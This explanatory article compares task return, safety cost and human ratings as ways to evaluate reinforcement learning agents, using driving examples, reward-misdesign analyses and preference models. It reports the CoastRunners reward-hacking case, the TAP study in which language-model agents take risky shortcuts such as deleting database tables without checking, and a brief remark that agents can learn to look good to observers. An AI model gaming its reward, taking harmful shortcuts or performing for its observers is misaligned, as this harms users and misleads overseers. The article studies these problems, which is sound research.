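# Human ratings and task return as measures of reinforcement learning agents where safety matters

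## What do task return and human ratings measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers usually grade an agent by its return, the total reward it collects over a run. People can also rate it. For example, a passenger can say whether a self-driving car felt safe, and a doctor can say whether a suggested dose makes sense. Human ratings and return may rank a set of agents in the same order or in opposite orders, so an engineer's choice between them matters a good deal where a mistake can hurt someone.

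### An agent and its return

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) worked with a simulated car that has to drive itself round a track in a game called Car Racing. The agent is the driving program. Its environment is everything the program has to deal with, including the track, the grass and the way the car handles. At each step the agent receives an image of the scene and sets the steering, accelerator and brake. Its policy is the rule that determines those settings from the image. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of situations and actions, for a whole run or part of one.

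The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number for each step. In this version of the game, the car gets +10 for reaching a new tile of road and −1 for veering onto the grass or the kerb. Whoever chose these numbers also decided that one new tile makes up for ten steps on the grass. That trade-off seems about right for a racetrack, but it would be unacceptable if the grass were a pavement with people on it.

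Return adds the rewards up. In the usual form, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an episode, meaning one complete run, lasts only three steps. The car reaches a new tile, cuts a corner over the grass, then reaches another new tile. With γ = 0.9:

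G = 10 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 17.2

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, describes the two extremes of γ. At γ = 1 all future rewards count equally, and the car's return is 19. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the return is 10. The return also depends on the order of the car's actions. At γ = 0.9, it drops to 16.1 if the car crosses the grass first and rises to 18.19 if it crosses the grass last, although the car does the same three things.

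Murphy gives two reasons to discount rewards. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, and it pushes the agent to finish sooner: at γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. However, it also shortens the agent's horizon. By Murphy's rule of thumb, an agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of about two seconds. With the same settings, the penalty for a collision ten seconds away is discounted to roughly 0.6 per cent of its full value.

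Agents learn from discounted return, but when researchers report how well a finished agent did, they often drop the discount and average over many runs. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), for example, averaged undiscounted episode totals over 128 episodes in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. A published return is therefore often an average of sums, and either step can hide one bad second.

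### Scales and choices

A human rating is a judgement of an agent's behaviour by a person, called the rater. Ratings come in two main forms. On a scale, the rater watches one clip and grades it, say from 1 to 5. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), White, Wu and colleagues suggest the labels "very bad", "bad", "ok", "good" and "very good". In a pairwise choice, the rater watches two clips and picks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds and let raters mark a pair as equally good or impossible to compare.

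When raters choose between two clips, they can call two poor clips equal but cannot say that both are poor, as Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. This omission matters a lot for safety. A car that mounts the pavement once a trip will beat one that does it twice, and will keep winning as long as its rivals are worse. On a rating scale, the rater can mark both cars as poor by giving each a 1.

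On a rating scale, one person may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and the same person's standard may change within an afternoon. White and colleagues name fatigue and attention span as reasons to expect inconsistent grades. Kharyal and colleagues add that people shift their standards as an agent improves. Scales are also coarse. Two clips rated "good" get the same score, even if every rater would prefer the same one in a direct comparison.

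The evidence is mixed on whether people find it easier to rate clips or to compare them. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. White and colleagues had 20 lay participants spend half an hour on each form. The participants gave about 14.03 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 choices, and found choosing more demanding. But the rating scale had only two grades, and a choice requires watching two clips rather than one, so the result is less informative about a five-point scale than it seems. In a separate test, one of the researchers trained a simulated running robot with scales of two to eight grades, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. The test involved only one person and three runs per scale, but the result is believable because it is hard to say what separates a 5 from a 6 out of 8.

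The two forms can be combined. Kazantzidis and colleagues asked the rater whether each clip in a pair was safe, and asked for a preference only if both were. The safety questions added little time, with answers taking 7.88 seconds on average, compared with 7.36 seconds for a choice without them.

### Who rates, and what they judge

Several kinds of people might rate the car's driving. A pedestrian at a crossing is a bystander, who bears some of the risk without benefiting from the ride. The passenger is the user, and a safety driver who shares the controls is a teammate. A driving examiner is a domain expert, who is trained to assess driving but may have no stake in it. These people can grade the same few seconds differently without anyone being mistaken. For example, the passenger may never notice a cyclist whom the examiner is watching, and the pedestrian does not care whether the car is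 late.

Human ratings depend on the question as much as on the person answering it. A car that stops at every shadow might get a yes to "Was it safe?" but not to "Did it get there?" or "Would you ride in it again?" Ratings also depend on the clip, since raters can't tell from two seconds of video whether a car reached its destination. The finding "people preferred agent A" is therefore incomplete without a description of who the people were, what they saw and what the researchers asked them.

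### From choices to a score

Grades on a scale can be averaged, with some care. Choices need another step, because an evaluator with a pile of them still has no score for any single agent. The common tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey. Each agent gets a positive number s, its strength, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

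P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose raters compare drivers A and B a hundred times and prefer A in 75 cases. Strengths of 3 for A and 1 for B fit this result, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If raters also prefer B to a third driver, C, two times in three, then C's strength is 0.5. The model predicts that raters would prefer A to C in 3 / 3.5 of comparisons, about 86 per cent, even if no one has compared them directly.

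Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the strength, u = ln s, which turns the formula into

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

In the example, u(A) is about 1.10 and u(B) is 0. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every driver's score would not change them. Bradley-Terry scores therefore have the same weakness as the choices they are based on. A high score means that raters preferred this driver to the others on offer, who may all have been very bad.

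The Elo system used in chess also turns a difference in points into a chance of winning. *TrueSkill(TM)*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, generalises Elo to track how uncertain each score is and to allow for draws.

The model places all agents on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard case. The same could happen with driving agents if raters judged one pair on speed and the next on smoothness. Raters also make mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the formula to people's choices, they assumed a 10 per cent chance that any given answer was random, reasoning that people still make errors even when one clip is plainly better.

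Each agent gets a score from the raters and a return from the environment. Rank agreement is the extent to which these two measures put the agents in the same order.

### Training on ratings and evaluating with them

Most research on human ratings of agents has used them for training, in place of a missing reward function. Christiano and colleagues established the usual method, in which people choose between clips and a second program fits a reward function to their choices, treating a clip's score as the sum of the rewards in it. The agent then learns to maximize this inferred reward. Kharyal and colleagues use a similar method with grades instead of choices.

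Here, ratings are used to evaluate how good a finished agent is. This use is easy to confuse with training because the same formula can serve both purposes. Fang and colleagues explain that, for language models, training applies Bradley-Terry to single responses to learn a reward function, while evaluation applies it to whole models to rank them.

Some studies use human feedback to train agents but make almost no use of it to evaluate them. White and colleagues trained agents on people's ratings, then graded the simulated cheetah and swimmer by the return from a hand-written reward function. They relied on watching videos only for a backflip, which had no suitable reward function. Kazantzidis and colleagues also used people's answers in training and graded the trained drivers by return and crash rates. Such studies treat ratings as good if they help an agent earn a high return, but this doesn't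 establish whether return is itself a good measure.

Christiano and colleagues and White and colleagues ran some experiments with a simulated rater, a program that always favours the clip with more reward. This is a sensible, inexpensive way to test a training method, but it gives no evidence that people agree with the return, because the researchers programmed the rater to agree. The formula for training on choices also assumes that people add up rewards as they watch, when they may be judging something else, such as regret, which is how much worse a trajectory is than the best possible one from the same starting point.

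### Safety cost

A third measure, safety cost, counts harmful events without a human rater and is kept separate from the return. In *ActSafe* (2024), for example, the reward depends on how near the agent is to its destination, and each collision with an obstacle adds a cost of 1. Tomilin and colleagues assign costs for collisions, speeding and leaving the permitted area, among other things, and call a policy safe if its cost per episode stays below 25. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), an earlier set of tasks, allows several costs at once, each with its own limit.

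One of the methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested subtracts the cost from the reward. The designer then has to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth, and an agent that makes enough progress can offset its collisions. With a ceiling on cost, the problem is to find the highest expected return among policies whose expected cost is at most d, so more progress cannot make up for exceeding the limit.

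An agent can have a good task return and a safety cost far above its target, and you could not see the problem from the return alone. *OmniSafe* (2023) reports that four standard algorithms trained only on reward had average costs between about 450 and 960 on simulated running tasks with a speed limit, against a target of 25.

The racing car is a milder example. The agent that learned directly from the game's reward function had the highest mean return in the study, around 2,800, but still sometimes drove on the grass. Among the agents that learned from people's choices, the one whose raters had also answered the safety question slowed down for bends and kept to the road. Over ten test drives, it had a lower return than an agent trained without that question, but it also spent a smaller share of steps on the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues would choose the faster agent for a real race and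 the careful one for a city centre.

A safety cost is still an automatic score, meaning that a computer calculates it without asking anyone, and it covers only the events that a designer thought to list. For example, a car that passes within a hand's breadth of a cyclist has a collision cost of zero, even though the cyclist would rate the pass as unsafe.

### When a domain is safety-relevant

A domain is safety-relevant when an agent's mistakes injure people, do lasting damage or cannot be undone. Driving and choosing drug doses both qualify, as does software if the agent can delete the only copy of a company's records. A racing game does not, because the player can restart after any crash.

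Average return is a reasonable score for a game partly because the game can be reset after a crash. Suppose a driving agent averages 2,800 points per trip, except that one trip in a thousand ends in a crash and scores zero. The crashes lower its average by 2.8 points, or 0.1 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from noise in most experiments. On a public road, people would most want to know about those crashes, and the average barely reflects them.

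Agents are also harder to measure in these domains. A car that learns only by trial and error has to hit a post to learn not to, and the racing agent that learned from the game's own rewards spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. An evaluator also cannot wait for the worst outcome and count how often it happens. For a car on a cliff road, Kazantzidis and colleagues would count driving close to the edge as the unsafe event, because people can stage and record that under controlled conditions.

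## How can the agent with the highest return get the lowest human rating?

Suppose three agents, Fast, Middle and Careful, each play one episode of the Car Racing game. The game gives +10 for each new tile of road and −1 for each step on the grass. Fast reaches 280 tiles and spends 60 steps on the grass, so its return is 2,800 − 60 = 2,740. Middle reaches 260 tiles with 20 steps on the grass, for a return of 2,580. Careful reaches 240 tiles, never leaves the road and gets 2,400.

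Several people then watch all three drives and rate the safety of each from 1 to 5. They give Fast a 1, Middle a 3 and Careful a 5. The rank agreement between return and ratings is −1, the lowest possible value, and the agent with the highest return has the lowest rating.

The return is added up correctly, and the raters answered the question they were given, but the two measures give different weight to a step on the grass. Middle takes 20 steps on the grass and gets 20 tiles further than Careful, so each of those steps gains it 10 points for the extra tile and loses it 1 point for being on the grass. Fast gets another 20 tiles further with 40 more steps on the grass, so each of those steps gains it 5 points before the 1-point penalty.

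A higher penalty would change the order:

| Penalty per step on grass | Fast | Middle | Careful | Order by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,740 | 2,580 | 2,400 | Fast, Middle, Careful |
| 7 | 2,380 | 2,460 | 2,400 | Middle, Careful, Fast |
| 10 | 2,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 | Middle and Careful level, then Fast |
| 12 | 2,080 | 2,360 | 2,400 | Careful, Middle, Fast |

Middle has a higher return than Fast once the penalty for a step on the grass exceeds 5, and Careful has a higher return than Middle once it exceeds 10. Ranking the agents by return therefore gives the raters' order only if that penalty is larger than the reward for a new tile.

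The threshold of 10 holds only for these three agents, so setting the penalty at 11 would not make the raters unnecessary. Suppose a fourth agent reaches 250 tiles by cutting one corner, with two steps on the grass. Its return stays above Careful's until the penalty passes 50. If the raters mark down any driver that touches the grass, the designer has to raise the penalty every time a more efficient corner-cutter appears. A ceiling on safety cost avoids this problem, although somebody still has to choose the ceiling.

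The same people would probably put Fast first if someone asked them which car to back in a race.

### A study with the same rewards

Kazantzidis and colleagues scored real agents with these two rewards. Their method, DROPJ, is meant for use when training a car on the road is unsafe and nobody has a suitable reward function.

The researchers first played the game 600 times and used the recordings to train a program that predicts the next image from the driver's action and what has happened so far. This program is a learned simulator, where driving onto the grass does no harm. A person then drove in the simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. The researchers cut the drives into clips of 20 steps and asked the person the safety and preference questions for 500 pairs of clips.

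The researchers converted each answer into a target between 0 and 1 for how strongly the first clip should beat the second. The target was 1 if only the first clip was safe, 0.75 if both were safe and the person preferred the first, and 0.5 if both were unsafe or equally good. The researchers then fitted a reward function to these targets with the Bradley-Terry formula. A difference of about 1.10 between the two clips' scores matches a target of 0.75, but no finite difference matches a target of 1, so fitting the safety answers keeps widening the difference. Safety answers also have a larger effect at the start, when the predicted chance is still 0.5, because their target is 0.5 away from it and a preference's target is only 0.25 away.

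The finished agent drives by planning. Every four steps, it tries 15 action sequences, each 15 steps long, in the learned simulator and adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence. It then carries out the first four actions of the best sequence.

The agent with the highest return, about 2,800, learned from the game's own rewards. Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute its occasional driving on the grass to this training, which maximised return rather than minimising time on the grass. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 10, an agent that maximises the sum should drive across the grass at some corners.

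*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, an earlier conference version of the study, by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, reports results for two agents that learned from people's answers. The agent trained with more weight on safety answers had a mean return of 2,097 and spent no steps on the grass. The agent trained with equal weights, which amounts to leaving out the safety question, had a mean return of 2,423 and spent 6.3 per cent of its steps on the grass, or about 63 in an episode of 1,000. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0058 for return and 0.0215 for grass), though each agent drove only ten times.

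The calculation from the invented example also applies here. The equal-weight agent lost 63 points for driving on grass, so it must have earned about 2,486 from tiles, 389 more than the safety-weighted agent. Dividing 389 by 63 gives 6.2, so the game's grass penalty would have to be more than six times as large for the safety-weighted agent, which stayed on the road, to have the higher return.

This is only a partial case of the reversal, because nobody rated the finished drivers, and the researchers themselves judged that the safety-weighted agent would suit a city centre. Support for the full reversal, in which the agent with the highest return is rated last, comes from the invented drivers and from partial cases like this one, where a higher return comes with behaviour that people would plausibly mark down.

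Return and safety do not always conflict, even in this game. A second version has potholes that slow the car down. There, the agent with more weight on safety hit fewer potholes and also had a higher return than an agent with equal weights, partly because the equal-weight agent kept getting stuck. Since hitting a pothole slows the car, the return already includes some of the harm, whereas cutting a corner over the grass may not slow the car at all. Return works worst as a measure when the harm falls entirely on someone else and doesn't slow the agent down.

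The second game also shows that improving one kind of safety can worsen another. An agent with slightly less weight on grass than on potholes kept a safe distance from the potholes, even if this meant driving on the grass. When the weights were reversed, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. A rater worried about the car's wheels and one worried about people on the verge could rank these two agents in opposite orders.

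A cautious agent can also annoy its raters. On very sharp turns, the safety-weighted agent usually prioritized staying on the road, even if it had to stop. It would probably get a good rating for safety but a bad one from a passenger in a hurry.

### Wrong answers and second opinions

If the best-scoring agent gets a 1 out of 5, an engineer may suspect that the raters are at fault. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how much wrong answers harm training, and their results also give some indication of how much people agree.

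They first corrupted 60 per cent of the answers for pairs in which both clips were safe. The agents trained on plain choices became much worse. The agent whose training included safety questions lost less of its return and still spent almost no time on the grass. Its training numbers for safe pairs could range only from 0.25 to 0.75, so even a wrong preference had less weight than a correct safety answer.

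The researchers then corrupted answers about pairs with at least one unsafe clip, and every agent's performance eventually collapsed. The agent with safety questions was somewhat resistant until 10 per cent of these answers were wrong, but its performance broke down after 15 per cent. A few mistaken safety judgements therefore did more damage than many mistaken preferences between safe drives.

People seem to make few damaging mistakes, at least in this game. A second person reviewed the same 600 pairs of clips as the first. Both skipped 172 of them, for reasons such as garbled images or unclear behaviour. Among the pairs both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 (2 per cent) where at least one clip was unsafe and 22 of the 97 (23 per cent) where both were safe.

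The agent that learned from the second person's answers had almost the same results as the original, with a mean return of 2,086 and no steps on the grass, but it drove close to the edge of the road slightly more often. The researchers think this is because the second person treated most clips near the edge as safe, whereas the first marked them unsafe or skipped them.

Two people are a very small sample, and they skipped the hardest clips. Still, it would be hard to dismiss a low safety rating as noise when the harm is as easy to see as a car on the grass. Ratings can also be wrong because people may judge the agent's decision instead of its outcome, and because some agents learn to look good to whoever is watching.

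### Harms with too low a price

In the three-driver example, the penalty is too low by a factor of ten. Published reward functions for self-driving cars have contained much larger errors. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car drives perfectly for half the route and then crashes with one in which it stays parked.

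Knox and colleagues assumed that everyone with a stake would rather leave the car parked than have it crash. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where a crash matters less, but the other six were for driving on roads.

The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, makes a good example. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for total damage to the car, and up to 2 points each for moving onto the pavement and into the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of one kilometre and a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves fully into the opposite lane and is wrecked halfway:

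Crash: 500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

Parked: 0

Complete trip: 1,000 + 0.05 × 60 = 1,003

The designers included a penalty for damage, but wrecking the car lowers the agent's return by as much as stopping 0.02 millimetres short. The crash would have a lower return than staying parked only if the penalty for total damage exceeded 501, about 25 million times its actual value.

An error like this is easy to miss because the crash still has a lower return than the complete trip. A crash ends the episode, so the car earns nothing for the other 500 metres, and an agent that can finish the route has a good reason to avoid crashing. The error causes problems when a safe trip is unlikely, as in thick fog. Most people would then want the car to wait, but setting off and crashing halfway has a higher return than waiting.

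Two reward functions passed this test, and Knox and colleagues then worked out how often a car could crash before staying put had the higher return. One of them was for crossing junctions. It gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes four seconds and has a return of 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second time limit gives −1, and crashing halfway gives −10.1. If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and waiting have the same expected return when

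0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.83. By this measure, a car that crashes at one junction in seven is better than one that never sets off. Since each crossing is only about 20 metres long, the break-even point is roughly one crash every 110 metres.

The other reward function that passed was stricter, with a break-even point of about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimated that this is still 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

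These calculations about reward functions do not show that any of the trained cars drove this badly. They use assumed routes and speeds, leave out discounting, and take it as given that people prefer the parked car. That preference seems safe to assume when the alternative is a crash, and the gaps are so large that different speeds or distances would hardly matter.

One practical reason to keep the crash penalty low is that an agent early in training that loses a huge number of points in every crash may learn that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. The reason hardly applies to evaluation, because a finished agent no longer needs to explore, so evaluators can use the full penalty.

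Some harms carry no penalty in the reward function. If it counts progress but not comfort, the agent loses no return by braking and accelerating sharply, even though the passenger feels every jolt. Return and ratings can then diverge even if every number in the reward function is right, because it leaves out something people care about.

An agent can also lose points for something that people would approve of. In 13 of the 19 papers, Knox and colleagues found rewards or penalties for how a car drives rather than for the results, such as a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for changing lanes. These are hints meant to speed up learning, and they are often sensible for that purpose. But a car that changes lanes to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian would lose points, even though its passengers would probably be grateful.

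Knox and colleagues also learned how eight of the teams chose their numbers. All eight used trial and error, adjusting the reward function until the trained agent behaved to their satisfaction. These scores therefore depended on human judgement from the start, but only the informal judgement of a few researchers. The numbers may also suit only the agents the researchers watched. A stronger agent, or one that trains for longer, may find ways to earn reward that never came up during the adjustments.

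### Rewards that agents can exploit

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a classic example from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and none directly for finishing it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

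Anyone judging this as a race would surely have ranked the boat last. Its score and its likely rating differ for a reason unrelated to the weights in the CARLA reward function. The designers wanted the agent to win races and used the targets as a stand-in for progress, which works only while the boat keeps moving along the course. A penalty for catching fire might only have made the agent circle more carefully.

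Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent for maximising exactly what its designers told it to maximise. They also describe a way to check a reward function for loopholes. An evaluator calculates the return of a trajectory that contains some undesirable behaviour, then changes the trajectory just enough to remove the behaviour and calculates the return again. If the original has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. A person must first notice the behaviour and recognise it as undesirable, because the return alone doesn't show that it is.

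In the driving papers, Knox and colleagues found no loopholes as spectacular as the boat's. They suspect that trial and error had already removed them, because a car that drives in circles is hard to overlook. Milder loopholes can survive, as in one racing study where the agent earned more for staying near the centre of the track, so its cars did not take the best line through bends. Few raters who know nothing about racing would notice that.

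### Rare harms that disappear in the average

Even if a reward function includes a sensible penalty for every harm, an agent that occasionally does something terrible can still have the highest average return. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in language model agents, programs that carry out written requests by operating other software.

In one task, a user asks the agent to delete three old price tables from a company database, which it can do in two steps. Deleting them is usually harmless, but in one episode out of ten, a nightly program still uses the tables, and 1,126 of the prices in them are stored nowhere else. The agent can find this out by checking first, but each check slightly lowers its reward, and checking is unnecessary in nine episodes out of ten.

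Dong and colleagues reduce the problem to two choices. The safe choice always earns 0.6. The risky one earns 1.3 nine times out of ten and −1.5 otherwise, so its average is

0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = 1.02

An agent that maximises average reward should therefore take the risk. Someone who stands to lose the only copy of their data may see it differently. To represent such a person, Dong and colleagues use a standard formula from economics, in which a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. It turns an uncertain reward r into its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that the person would value just as much:

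CE = −(1/κ) × ln(average of e^(−κr))

The number κ (kappa) measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. With κ = 2, a value Dong and colleagues use in a worked example, the risky choice has a certainty equivalent of about −0.37. The safe choice keeps its value of 0.6 because it involves no risk. The risky choice is therefore much worse for this person, even though its average is higher.

The researchers trained three small open models with two methods. GRPO is a common way of training language models. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it optimizes average reward. The researchers' own method, TAP (tail-aware post-training), gives the worst attempts in each group far more weight.

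They used three sets of tasks. SafeTask, which they built themselves, has 1,295 office jobs like the one with the price tables. In CAPE-Bench, a hidden fact, such as who owns a file, determines whether the agent may do what the user asks. In the shop tasks of τ-bench, a customer may change their mind just before the agent acts. The hidden danger is present in 12.4 per cent of episodes on SafeTask and 10 per cent on the other two. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the results were as follows:

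| | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask: harm when the danger is present | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| SafeTask: jobs completed when it is absent | 96.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| CAPE-Bench: harm when the danger is present | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| CAPE-Bench: jobs completed when it is absent | 64.8% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| τ-bench: harm when the danger is present | 51.2% | 55.2% | 3.1% |
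| τ-bench: jobs completed when it is absent | 16.3% | 13.7% | 20.0% |

On CAPE-Bench, training for average reward made the agent better at its job but nearly three times as likely to do harm when the danger was present. Because the danger is rare, the trained agent does harm in about 9 per cent of all episodes, so a user who gives it one job will most likely be pleased with it. If the user makes the same request 16 times, the chance of at least one harmful result is 74 per cent, up from 38 per cent before training.

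An average of separate ratings can hide rare harm, much as an average of returns can. If people rated every run of the GRPO agent on CAPE-Bench, giving 1 out of 5 to each harmful run and 5 to all the others, its average rating would be about 4.7. Rare harm leads to a low rating only if raters are allowed to rate the agent as a whole and either see the harmful runs or know how often they happen.

Harm also rose after GRPO and fell after TAP in the other two models, but some of the reductions were small. TAP lowered OLMo-3-7B's harm on SafeTask from 84.8 to 81.6 per cent, and instructing the untrained model to be careful did slightly better, at 80.0 per cent. Even Qwen3-8B still did harm in two thirds of the SafeTask episodes with a hidden danger.

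A higher penalty corrected the order in the three-driver example, but it was not enough when Dong and colleagues trained with GRPO. With the penalties multiplied by 4 and then by 8, Qwen3-8B still did harm in 98.6 and 94.3 per cent of the dangerous episodes on SafeTask. This is because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group by their spread. If one attempt out of 32 does harm, a larger penalty also widens the spread, so that attempt's rescaled score levels off at −√31, or about −5.6, however large the penalty gets. The attempts that checked first still rank just below those that took the risk and did no harm. In groups where no attempt did harm, the larger penalty has no effect.

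A better penalty for harm can therefore correct an evaluation without correcting an agent's training. Limiting the rate of harm didn't help much either. On SafeTask, Qwen3-8B did harm in 99.1 per cent of the dangerous episodes after training with such a limit. On CAPE-Bench, the limit reduced harm relative to GRPO for the other two models but increased it for Qwen3-8B.

Dong and colleagues designed these experiments to produce a conflict. They kept a SafeTask job only if acting immediately had a higher expected reward than the best safe approach. For the other two sets, they chose the penalty for a check so that the shortcut came out ahead by 0.10. For two of the three models, every SafeTask request also included a line telling them to use as few steps as possible. The results are good evidence of how training on average reward affects agents when a shortcut earns more on average, but they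 don't show how common such tasks are in real offices. No users rated the agents either, as the study calculated the "user's satisfaction" with a formula.

People do not always prefer the cautious option. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues let a simple agent choose between investments, using American returns from 1927 to 2025. Shares earned an average of 12.2 per cent a year, but lost an average of 14.4 per cent in the worst 25 per cent of years. Treasury bills, short-term loans to the government, earned an average of 3.3 per cent and still gained 0.2 per cent in their worst years. GRPO settled on shares, while TAP settled on Treasury bills and so gave up almost nine percentage points a year for safety. Someone saving for a pension thirty years away might well give the TAP agent the lower rating, because good years can make up for a bad one. A high average is much weaker evidence in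 favour of an agent that might delete the 1,126 prices, because nothing makes up for losing them.

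## What are people judging when they rate an agent?

A person can agree with every number in an agent's reward function and still disagree with its return about how well the agent did. The return for a clip counts only what happens in the clip, but someone watching a car speed towards a wall is probably also thinking about what will happen next. Ratings also depend on what the researchers ask, what the rater believes the agent can do, and whether the rater has to work with it.

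### Adding up rewards or looking ahead

Most research on people's choices assumes that raters add up the rewards they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return, because it covers only part of a run. If R is a clip's partial return, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

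Knox and colleagues proposed a different model, in which raters judge how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. This shortfall is the clip's regret. It depends on the value V of a situation, which is the highest return an agent could expect from there to the end of the run:

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

The first term is what the agent could have achieved from the start of the clip. The bracket contains what it actually collected plus what it can still achieve. Raters tend to choose the clip with less regret:

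P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(B) − regret(A)))

To show the difference, Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. Clip A shows the car heading for the wall and stops just before a crash that is now unavoidable. In clip B, the car is already about to crash but escapes with a scrape, which is the best outcome still available. With invented numbers:

| | Clip A: heading for the wall | Clip B: escaping with a scrape |
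|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −50 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 50) = 50 | −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 |

A rater who adds up rewards would prefer clip A 99 per cent of the time because it has the higher partial return. Clip B has less regret, so a rater who judges by regret would almost always prefer it, as most people surely would.

The two models disagree here because clip A stops too early. If it ran one second longer, it would include the crash, its partial return would fall to −50, and both models would favour clip B. The models make identical predictions when two clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. An evaluator can therefore remove this source of disagreement by showing whole runs from the same starting point. The raters in the three-driver example watched whole drives, so their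 ratings differed from the return because they weighed driving on grass differently, not because they had to predict what would happen next.

The models can also make different predictions when nothing dangerous is happening. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) give an example in which every step has a reward of −1 and both clips last two steps, so each has a partial return of −2. In one clip the agent makes the best move each time, so its regret is 0. In the other it goes the wrong way and has a regret of 4, for the two wasted steps and the two it needs to undo them. A rater who only added up rewards would have no preference between the clips.

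### Lucky escapes

Chance makes regret harder to define. Suppose a car can wait at a red light for 0 points or drive through it. Driving through earns 1 point if the car gets across, but one time in a hundred another car hits it and it loses 500. On average, driving through earns

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 500 = −4.01

Now suppose a clip shows the car getting across unharmed. Its partial return is 1, and the regret formula above gives 0 − (1 + 0) = −1. By either measure, running the light looks better than waiting. To avoid rewarding luck, Knox and colleagues compare each action with the best one available before chance decides the result:

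regret of an action = V(s) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if an agent takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. Running the light has a regret of 0 − (−4.01) = 4.01 whether or not the car is hit, and waiting has a regret of 0.

A rater who judges decisions in this way marks down the lucky driver as much as the unlucky one. That would be very useful for safety, because most dangerous decisions turn out fine and a short test may not include any that end badly. But people can also judge by results. Knox and colleagues suspect that raters can do either, and that training or the way researchers collect the answers can influence which they do.

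### Evidence from a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online, who first learned a game in which a van crosses a grid of streets. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move loses 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers presented the points as dollars and let people drive the van, then asked each person to choose one clip from each of 40 to 50 pairs.

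The final data contained 1,812 choices from 50 people. Knox and colleagues scored each model's predictions using a loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people chose. Guessing 50:50 has a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 54 per cent for the answer a person gave. Regret had a loss of 0.57, which corresponds to about 57 per cent. Regret therefore predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them very well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because people could answer that two clips were equally good, and no model can do better than 0.69 on those answers.

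A second analysis is more persuasive. The researchers took pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return and checked whether people also responded to how much the van's prospects improved or worsened during each clip. They did, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, so something other than the rewards in the clips was clearly affecting their choices.

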